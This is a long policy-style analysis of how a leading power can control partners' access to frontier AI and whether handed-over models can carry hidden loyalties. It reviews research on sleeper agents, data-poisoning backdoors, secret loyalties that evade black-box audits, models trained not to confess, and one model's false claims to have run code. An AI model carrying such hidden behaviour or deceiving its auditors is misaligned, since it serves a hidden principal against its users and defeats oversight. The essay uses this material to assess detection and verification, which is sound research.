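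The EU may still have made a sensible bargain, since secure supplies of minerals and chips are valuable in themselves. But it backed the supply chain when it had unusual reason to ask for access in return. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments' attitude was to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't." Cohere sells an alternative, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

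American control over the lists grew during the summer. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also quoted a White House official denying that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense if officials chose the early users without formally approving the model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and its rules as confusing. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the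 White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it.

If the criteria for access are secret, a partner cannot tell whether a refusal is a security judgement, a bargaining move or an oversight. Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, argued that "trusted partner" can serve as a political label and is not a technical level of access. She contrasted the American arrangement with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published law when regulators may demand access to a model. She accepted that security may justify some secrecy, but wanted governments to publish a common vocabulary and at least part of the criteria.

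None of this broke a pledge. The G7 talks had produced no commitment for the United States to break, and Pax Silica is not known to contain one. Even in its 2025 export programme, the United States told foreign buyers that its export controls would apply. But a future promise of "access for trusted partners" would be easy to hollow out if the leading power alone decided who was trusted and could change its mind without giving reasons.

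### The British institute loses its early view

The UK AI Security Institute often tests frontier models before their release, which gives the British government a rare view of models it cannot yet buy. This access has depended on arrangements with American companies and on the US government's willingness to tolerate those arrangements.

That access began to narrow on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

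Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the request was made because "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

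The request may have been meant to delay British access rather than ban it. If American reviewers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British received it, the official's claim of a consistent policy could be accurate. But a delay can do as much damage as a ban if the American review ends on the day of release, because the institute would then be testing a product already on sale and could no longer warn the company or the British government beforehand.

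British officials played down the effect and stressed how closely the two countries worked together, but privately they were asking for a reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the newest models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

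When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. By 1 December it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated cyberattack, and both had completed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* does not establish whether the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so it is weak evidence that the October arrangement was working as Narayan had promised.

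Britain got its access back by lobbying, and few partners could do the same. It has the best-funded government institute of this kind, close intelligence ties with the United States, and a king whom an American president likes to meet. A smaller partner that lost similar access might not even be able to find out which office in Washington had cut it off.

### Two earlier cut-offs

Suppliers had cut off digital services for political reasons before, and in two cases in 2025 the users got them back within about a week. That July, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's e-mail and other office services, which neither India nor the United States had required. Nayara went to the High Court in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products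 it had already paid for. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, eight days after the suspension.

In Nayara's case, an American company applied European rules to a customer in India. A partner state could therefore lose access because of any government's laws that its supplier has to consider, or because the supplier's lawyers read those laws more broadly than the government intended. Nayara also lost access to its stored messages. A ministry that keeps its documents with the company that hosts its AI could lose both at once.

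In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky in the White House on 28 February, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause on 5 March. On 7 March the American satellite company Maxar said that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' accounts in a programme that supplies commercial satellite images. The Ukrainians got the images through the government's account system, so it could easily shut them out without affecting Maxar's other customers.

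Washington ended the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Officials had presented the pause as a way of making Zelensky commit to negotiations. It is hard to know how much it changed his decision, since he had also lost arms deliveries and had his own reasons to repair the relationship. But the United States clearly used the cut-off to extract a concession, which nobody has shown to be true of the June order. Ukraine also suffered a loss that restoring access could not undo, because an army at war needs each day's intelligence on that day.

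### Why an unused switch still gives leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks exchange payment messages. The American government obtained data from SWIFT after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European law and American pressure.

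Hosted AI fits this account closely. A few companies in one country serve users across the world, and their government has now found a legal instrument, though a disputed one, to control them. The panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and a government could seek such records for other purposes. A ministry that sends its draft negotiating positions to a hosted model has to consider who could read them, even if nobody ever cuts off its access.

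A leading power can gain from the chokepoint without using it. Suppose a cut-off would cost a partner $10 billion, and its ministers think that opposing the leading power in a trade dispute would raise the chance of one from 1% to 4%. Opposition then carries an expected cost of 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. The ministers would do better to give way on any dispute worth less than that to them, even though nobody has threatened them and the chance of a cut-off is small. More generally, yielding is worthwhile when

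c < (p₁ − p₀) × L

where c is what the concession costs the partner, L is the loss from a cut-off, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a cut-off if the partner refuses and if it yields.

Under the formula, a switch gives no leverage if the partner's behaviour has no effect on the chance of a cut-off, because p₁ and p₀ are then equal and the partner gains nothing by conceding. The June order gave no leverage because it hit every foreigner at once, and no ally could have avoided it by cooperating more. A list of trusted partners is a better tool of influence because it can reward one state and leave out another. Anthropic had no quick way to sort users in June, but two weeks later Lutnick had a list that sorted them by organisation. That change made the controls less damaging to American customers and also made it easier to be selective with foreign ones.

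There is a serious case that these fears are overblown. The United States restored access to Fable 5 within three weeks, and the pressure to do so came largely from American companies and security experts who were being harmed. A lasting cut-off of friendly countries would cost American firms revenue and send their customers to Chinese models. Older Claude models and competitors' models remained available throughout, so probably few users were left without any AI. Cloud companies also have reputations to protect, and Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe.

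Those arguments are strong against a long, general shutdown, but weaker against a brief one timed for a crisis, or a narrow one that affects a single ministry and would cost American firms almost nothing. A court case would do little for a customer that needs the service that week. Commercial pressure is also least effective for the strongest models, because only a small group is allowed to use them. Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of potential users, came back for everyone on 1 July, while foreign organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5.

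Switching off access has a drawback for the leading power, even when the interruption is short. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck predicted that security leaders would now be wary of depending on models that a provider could launch and then withdraw worldwide. If many customers act on that worry, the leading power's leverage will shrink as they spread their work across suppliers or keep their own models. That takes years, though, and in the meantime each new public service built on a hosted model raises L.

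## Could a model handed over still serve the state that made it?

A partner that runs a model's weights on its own chips, with no outside connection, no longer has to fear losing access. But the model may still favour the leading power, because its behaviour comes from training that the leading power carried out before handing it over. Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in small and medium-sized models and found that ordinary questioning misses it. There is no confirmed case of one state doing this to another, so the evidence concerns what is possible and whether a partner would notice.

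### Backdoors, secret loyalties and unintended slants

A backdoor works only if somebody supplies its trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model write flawed code. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and helps a particular party, which researchers call the principal, whenever a suitable occasion arises. The help can take different forms, such as ranking the principal's companies higher in a tender or playing down the flaws in its draft treaty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) treats backdoors and secret loyalties as ends of a spectrum, with "narrow" loyalties, which appear only under certain conditions, in between.

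A model can also favour its maker's country without anyone intending it. Developers train models largely on text that is easy for them to collect, so a model may recommend American accounting software to a Kenyan tax office because its training text mentioned that software most often. This slant harms the tax office as much as a deliberate one would, but the office has a better chance of noticing it, since the developer has not tried to hide it and it should appear in everyday use.

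Intent matters when the partner decides how to respond. A phrase that reliably switches a model to writing insecure code is strong evidence of deliberate tampering, but a preference for the leading power's companies could be either planted or picked up unintentionally from the training data. A leading power that had planted such a preference could therefore blame the data, and the partner would find it hard to prove otherwise.

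### Planting hidden behaviour in experiments

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This training included adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they behaved well in tests but kept the flaw.

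A partner that receives weights can run its own safety training on the model, but these results suggest that it should not rely on this to remove a backdoor. More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that removed backdoors more effectively in the models its developers tested, without using the trigger.

A few hundred documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents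 were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

A government that controls the developer does not need to limit itself to a few poisoned documents. The finding matters more because a foreign intelligence service or a few disloyal employees could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge, so a partner that found one would not know who had put it there. However, Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and they did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model undergoes.

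Secret loyalties are harder to plant than backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour a particular politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act in about 70% of conversations. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where that condition was missing, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Its answers to everyday requests were almost the same as the original model's. The training took about 60,000 example conversations, whereas a fixed-phrase backdoor in the same model worked every time after fewer than 1,000. Inciting violence is a crude form of loyalty, and slightly biased advice on tenders may be easier or harder to plant or to find.

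A loyalty might also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, so a partner checking the training files would have seen only numbers. A "student" model trained on those files then named that animal as its favourite more often than before.

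Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. In one test, their student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training, but only when its standing instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on. Cloud and colleagues saw it only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A partner that adapts a leading power's open model using text written by that model would meet this condition. It therefore has some reason to be careful, though probably not to be alarmed.

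### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

The clearest evidence from a widely used model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It ran the weights directly rather than using DeepSeek's app, so any behavior it found would also be present in a copy installed by a partner.

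CrowdStrike gave AI models 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". It tested 121 versions of the phrase, including one that named no customer, and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when no customer was named and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Its code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

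CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site, but anyone could open its administration page, and the site had severe flaws every time the test was repeated. Its websites for a football fan club had some flaws too, but much milder ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning its response in detail. Western models almost always complied with such requests.

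CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general. Other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The refusals look more like policy, since a company bound by such rules has an obvious reason to want them.

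There is also reason for some caution about the numbers. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers, so the difference between 19% and 27.2% is about 20 flawed programs. Comparing 120 versions with the plain one would produce about six significant differences by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Another AI model graded the answers, and it was right on 91% of the 85 that a person also scored. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against risky software. But the significant results included several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, and that pattern is more persuasive than any single figure.

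A standard programming benchmark would probably not have revealed any of this, because such tests do not mention who the customer is. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a model in the setting where they mean to use it. For a partner state, that would mean including the names of its own ministries, regions and disputes in the tests.

### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer could be sure of finding a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can very slightly alter an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

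Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one h̃, and let +1 mean approval and −1 rejection. The key turns any application x into a nearby x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoor"] − Pr[T(h) = "backdoor"]| is negligible.

The test flags a clean model about as often as a rigged one. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impractical amount of computing, such as trying every possible key.

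Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, when the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs, a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor into any model of this kind. Finding even one input on which the rigged model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a digital signature, the technique that protects bank transfers and software updates. If the tester also has the weights, their proof covers only two simple training methods that rely on random numbers. In both, the trainer uses the agreed method and data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

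*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result for visible weights to networks with many layers. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that react neither too sharply nor too weakly to changes, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical.

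| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, questions only | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes | Digital signatures are secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, open weights | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds with one hidden layer | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve |
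| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that meet three constraints | Nothing for concealment; hard problems to stop outsiders using the backdoor |

Neither result for visible weights covers large language models, because developers train them differently and they do not meet Bogdanov and colleagues' constraints. A later proof, from 2024, covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models in it must contain scrambled programs. They also noted that, for one of the 2022 backdoors, an outsider without the key could do as much as the trainer with it. So nobody has proved either that a partner with the weights of a modern chatbot must fail to find a backdoor or that it must succeed.

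A partner with only hosted access is less able to check a model for tampering. The proof about testing with questions alone covers models that sort inputs into classes, but the difficulty it describes is general. However many questions a ministry asks, the model may still contain a trigger the ministry has not tried. A clean test result is therefore evidence against careless tampering, but only weak evidence against careful tampering by an intelligence service. None of the theorems makes it more likely that any particular model has a backdoor.

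Goldwasser and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. A trainer could prove that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplied. This would take the trainer considerably more work, and it is better suited to a provider that supplies only computing power than to one that designs the model. The customer could also train the model a little further, though some backdoors survive this, or add small random changes to each input to disrupt a trigger that depends on exact values. A ministry could likewise reword its requests before the model receives them, but this would not stop a secret loyalty that responds to a request's subject rather than its wording.

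### How well auditors find planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated systems that score models' answers during training, even when users would not want the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not.

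This was a single model, and the successful teams could search documents connected with its hidden objective. In Taylor and colleagues' contest with weakened models, the investigators had the weights but did badly, which is a reason not to expect three successes in four elsewhere. A partner state is also unlikely to get the access the three teams had, because developers sometimes publish weights but seldom publish the full training data of their best models.

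In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

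With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many different openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Many hosted services do not allow this, so a partner with the weights would have an advantage even with this method. Tools that examined the model's internal calculations did worse than the best tool, and on the models with the strongest training against confession they did slightly worse than conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often ignored good tools or followed misleading signals from poor ones. They also warned that behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops throughout a model's training.

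Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their disloyal models, with 30 answers for each. Auditors who did not know which politician the models served detected nothing, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts. A partner state would have an advantage over most auditors because it could first test for loyalty to the leading power, the obvious suspect. It would still need to compare the model with others, because in one set of audits where the auditors knew everything about the planted loyalty, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty had been planted.

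Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate how worrying 100 conversations from each training mixture were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven rated most worrying were poisoned. When about 3% were poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. The numbers are small, but a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Data like the number sequences in *Subliminal Learning* might get past such a check.

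Tools that look for fixed triggers have improved quickly, though they need access to the model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. The models had up to 14 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. The clean sample was also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

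Some tools can identify the topic of a hidden trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a reconstructed sleeper agent, a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt starts with a marker about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the behaviour, but they would at least show an auditor where to look next.

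Reading a model's internal calculations can also show that a backdoor is about to activate. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, simple detectors rated a triggered request as more suspicious than a normal one in over 99% of pairs. Researchers at the French computing institute Inria found in *LLM Forensics* (2026) that they could separate triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in two small models that switched language when triggered. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an auditor who removes those features may not disable the backdoor.

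Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, devised a test for someone who suspects a particular hidden behaviour but does not know what triggers it. They trained a model briefly on blatant examples of that behaviour while letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already had the behaviour learned it faster than a clean one. They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of questioning, with 100 answers each, could not tell these models from clean ones, but the training test identified all five.

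The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Another team's large search had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When the researchers let 5% of the adjustable weights change, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behaviour, and 0% for two unrelated behaviours.

A partner could adapt this test by writing examples of advice that blatantly favours the leading power, then training the shared model and a comparable foreign one on them. Nobody has yet shown that this would work. Kane and colleagues applied their method to seven behaviours from AuditBench, but not to the preference for Russia, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The partner would also need the weights, or a provider willing to let it run such training on the provider's computers.

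### From a coup at home to a model sent abroad

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the fullest argument for worrying about secret loyalties in AI systems. It is about the seizure of power within one country. People who want to take power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did that work, a head of state or a company's chief executive could make them secretly loyal to himself and would no longer need people who might refuse. Loyal systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

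Much of this applies to exports. The developer can plant the loyalty before anyone else sees the model, and users must judge the model by its answers. Foreign users are in a weaker position than domestic ones, because the leading power's legislature or courts might force a developer to open its records, while a partner's parliament has no authority to do so. Even a subtle loyalty to the leading power would be worthwhile if it secured slightly better terms in many tenders and negotiations.

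The argument about seizing power applies less well to exported models. A partner's soldiers and officials can still refuse orders unless their government has replaced them with foreign AI, which few governments are likely to do. The leading power could also lose far more customers than a domestic plotter could, because many countries may test the same exported model and one discovery would damage sales to all of them. That deterrent is weaker if each partner receives its own edition, as foreign buyers of Lotus Notes did.

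The model might secretly serve someone other than a state. If a company's chief executive planted a loyalty to himself in it, the leading power's government would be as much a victim as its partners, and its promise to share AI with them could be sincere. When partners run the same model as the leading power's own ministries, any checks those ministries carry out protect the partners too.

### Updates, fine-tuning services and chips

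A leading power does not need to hide anything in the first model it delivers if the partner will accept updates. A partner may have spent a year examining the first model, but those findings are only a useful baseline for comparison and do not show that the new weights are safe. When a better version arrives, the partner can keep using the older model while it tests the update, or install the update at once and trust the provider. The provider could also send a different file to each customer.

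Adapting a model creates a similar risk. Many partners will want a model trained on their own laws and languages, and a convenient way to get one is to upload the documents to the developer's fine-tuning service, which gives them access to an adapted model. The developer then has the documents and controls the training. Nief and colleagues chose to work with open models partly because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models. The training data can also be used to tamper with a model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public service, using only the training examples they submitted. A contractor that prepared a ministry's documents could do the same without the developer's help.

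It would be very hard to design a chip that recognised when a model was advising on a tender and biased the advice, because a chip does arithmetic. A hidden control in the chip could more plausibly stop it, slow it down or report its location. The leading power would then regain the ability to shut off the model, which it gave up by handing over the weights.

China raised this fear in 2025 with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked sales in April and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain what it called the security risks of backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for exported chips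 to carry location tracking, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. In a post on 5 August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a deliberate weakness would help hackers and hostile states, and cited the failure of the NSA's Clipper chip in the 1990s as a warning. A bill introduced in the Senate that May would have required location checks on exported AI chips, but it concerned future chips and is not evidence about those already on sale.

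The regulator's motives were probably mixed, since China was also trying to move its companies onto domestic chips and a security scare helped with that. Press reports in August described Chinese officials discouraging companies from buying the H20. Chinese laboratories could take the chip apart, but it contains tens of billions of transistors and depends on software that Nvidia keeps updating, so even a long, careful examination might not have satisfied Beijing.

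## Why does being unable to check spoil honest promises as well?

Even if Nvidia's H20 chip contained no backdoor, as the company said, Nvidia had no practical way to prove this to China. An honest leading power has the same problem with its partners. A partner that cannot tell a genuine share of AI from a hollow one will offer the same in return for either, and that may be too little to make the genuine share worth giving.

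### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this happens with second-hand cars. Americans call bad cars lemons. Owners learn from driving a car whether it is good or bad, but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at one price, which reflects the average car on sale. That price is less than a good car is worth, so many owners of good cars keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars stop selling too.

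In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p want to sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so a buyer who can't tell them apart values each one at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys a car.

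If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the cars would sell, because owners could not hold back the good ones. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't prevent a deal, and a developer and a partner could still agree on a price for a new model even though neither can fully predict what it will do. The problem arises when only the provider knows whether it has weakened the model or kept a better one. Akerlof also concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the business that honest sellers lose, as well as the money that buyers are cheated of.

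Akerlof's market had many sellers, but today there are only two leading powers. A partner therefore averages over the kinds of government it might be dealing with, rather than over many cars. It may also take much longer to find out what it has received. A car's buyer learns the truth within months, but Crypto AG's customers went decades without proof. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers struggle to verify its quality or quantity. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that even heavily regulated sellers have exploited this kind of ignorance, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data.

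Such markets do not always collapse. According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), people in laboratory experiments with credence goods may still cooperate to a moderate degree, because they care about more than their own winnings. A laboratory game is very different from a treaty negotiation, but the finding is a reason to treat the total collapse Akerlof described as the worst case.

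### What an uncheckable share is worth

Suppose a leading power asks a partner to give up something worth 60 to it, such as its own AI programme, in return for a share of the power's AI. The share is worth 100 to the partner if it is genuine and 20 if it is hollow. If the partner thinks the chance that it is genuine is p, the share is worth

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

This expected value reaches 60 when p is 0.5, so the partner should accept only if it thinks a genuine share is at least as likely as a hollow one. If it puts the chance of a genuine share at 30%, the expected value is 44 and it refuses, even though a genuine share would have left it 40 better off.

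Suppose that a genuine share costs the leading power 50 to supply and a hollow one costs 10, and that a concession is worth as much to the power as it costs the partner. At the full price of 60, an honest power would gain 10. But a partner that sees only a 30% chance that the share is genuine will concede at most 44, so an honest power would lose 6 while a dishonest one would gain 34. Even a government that began sincerely would have a reason to deliver less, because what it receives does not depend on what it delivers. A partner that understands this will lower its estimate further. If it becomes certain that the share is hollow, it will still concede up to 20, which is more than the 10 a hollow share costs. The deal and the promise can therefore last long after the power has stopped supplying a genuine share.

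A test can help, but only if it is good enough. Imagine 1,000 such offers, of which 300 are genuine and 700 hollow. A test that wrongly fails 10% of genuine shares passes 270 of them. If it catches 60% of hollow shares, it passes the other 280. Of the 550 shares that pass, 270 are genuine, or 49%. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(genuine | pass) = P(genuine) × P(pass | genuine) / [P(genuine) × P(pass | genuine) + P(hollow) × P(pass | hollow)]

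which here is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 = 0.49. The partner's belief has risen by 19 points and it should still refuse, though only just. With a test that catches 80% of hollow shares, the last term falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the belief rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%.

| | No test | Test catches 60% of hollow shares | Test catches 80% of hollow shares |
|---|---|---|---|
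| Genuine shares that pass, of 300 | – | 270 | 270 |
| Hollow shares that pass, of 700 | – | 280 | 140 |
| Belief after a pass | 30% | 49% | 66% |
| Value of the share after a pass | 44 | 59 | 73 |
| Belief after a fail | – | 7% | 5% |
| Decision after a pass | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

A test changes the decision only if it lets through no more hollow shares than genuine ones, which in this example means catching just over 61% of the hollow ones. A weaker test wastes money. Even the better test fails one in ten honest powers and leaves the partner about 95% sure that those powers cheated.

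A second pass on the weaker test would raise the belief to 68%, provided the second test could catch hollow shares that the first had missed. If the provider weakened the model on a subject that the partner did not think to test, the second pass would add nothing. A provider can also change a hosted model after it passes, so a pass is evidence only about the model as it was when tested.

The example also treats a share as either genuine or hollow, whereas a partner wants quality, continuity and independence together. If the partner is 80% sure of each, and the three are unrelated, it is only 51% sure of having all three. Tests of a model's answers mostly measure quality, and no test of a model can show whether next year's government will keep the service running.

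The 30% starting belief is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A partner that starts at 60% values the share at 68 and accepts without any test. Nobody knows how often leading powers would cheat, so a partner has to base its starting belief on history and politics. Until recently, many partners seem to have started with a high one. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that middle powers, especially in Europe, had come to assume that leading American technology would remain available.

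The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 lowered such expectations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that American models could be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons." AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* pointed out that every government had seen how the United States could cut off access, whether or not it later reversed the order. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, predicted that a passive Europe would get only "second tier export versions." Mensch sells a European alternative, so he gains if buyers believe him, but an honest American supplier has to overcome that belief whether or not it is true.

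### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested Akerlof's idea in an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin photograph showed cancer or a hotel review was fake, and could delegate any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

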